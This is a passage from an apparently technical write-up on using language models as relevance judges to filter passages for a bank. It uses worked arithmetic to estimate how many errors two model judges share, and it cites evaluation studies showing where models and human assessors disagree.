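Shared errors can make the recall of the chain higher than independent errors would. Suppose a small model and a larger one would each drop 10% of the useful passages if shown all of them. Together they keep 81% of the useful passages if their errors are independent, and 90% if they drop exactly the same ones. Shared errors do harm when a bank relies on one model to catch another's mistakes, because a related model will tend to repeat them. The model that writes the answer can't catch them either, because it never receives the dropped passages.

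Using models from different companies may not solve this. Fröbe, Parry and colleagues found in 2025 that model assessors agree with one another more than with human assessors, and the models in the Brazilian audit study did the same. High agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

For yes/no labels, it is possible to calculate how many errors two judges share. Suppose each differs from the assessors on 20% of passages. Whenever only one of them differs, the judges also disagree with each other. Independent errors would make them disagree on 32% of passages. If they disagree on only 16%, the share on which both differ from the assessors is

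(20% + 20% − 16%) / 2 = 12%,

compared with 4% for independent errors. More generally, if two judges have equal error rates and agree with each other more often than with the assessors, they share more than half of their errors. This applies to simple agreement, not to kappa, and some of the "errors" may be the assessors' own.

### Whether a second judge helps

Suppose two judges each miss 20 of 100 useful passages, and a bank keeps every passage that either judge accepts. If their errors were independent, the bank would expect to lose four useful passages. If the judges have 12 misses in common, it loses 12. The second judge then recovers eight of the passages the first one missed, half as many as it would with independent errors.

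Asking the same model in a different way can help far less. In the LLMJudge competition, one participant ran UMBRELA on GPT-4o twice, once asking for a number and once for the name of a grade, such as "highly relevant". The participant also submitted a third set, made up of the lower of the two grades for each passage. The published figures for the three sets imply that the number prompt missed 640 of the 1,185 passages that the assessors had graded 2 or 3, and that the name prompt recovered only four of those 640.

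Judges from different families probably share fewer errors than that, but they still have trouble with the same queries. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (Mohtadi and Demartini, 2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Llama 3.1 with human assessors on the two TREC collections that Balog and colleagues used. It groups similar query-passage pairs and looks for queries on which a judge agrees with the assessors in some groups but not in others.

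Disagreements between models and human assessors were concentrated in certain kinds of query, especially those that asked for definitions, asked about policies or used ambiguous terms. When a query asked for Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, assessors accepted passages about Medicare's coverage of two breathing devices, but models applied a narrower technical definition and rejected them. On cost questions, models sometimes accepted only passages with specific figures, while assessors also accepted descriptions.

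The study doesn't report how many passages several judges got wrong together. Its examples come from queries selected because at least two judges were inconsistent on them, so they were bound to show some overlap. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may handle such definitions better.

Balog and colleagues recommend using several models as judges to reduce any preference for one model family, and checking the results against human labels on a representative sample. For a filter, the most informative check is to run both judges on passages that analysts have already labelled useful and count how many of the first judge's misses the second recovers. The second judge also adds false alarms, so the bank should compare the pair with a single judge whose threshold is lowered to keep the same number of passages.

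If the second judge recovers almost nothing, a method less similar to the first judge may do better. Keyword search can find exact terms that a model misses, and a classifier trained on the analysts' own labels has the kind of extra information that Soboroff's exception requires.
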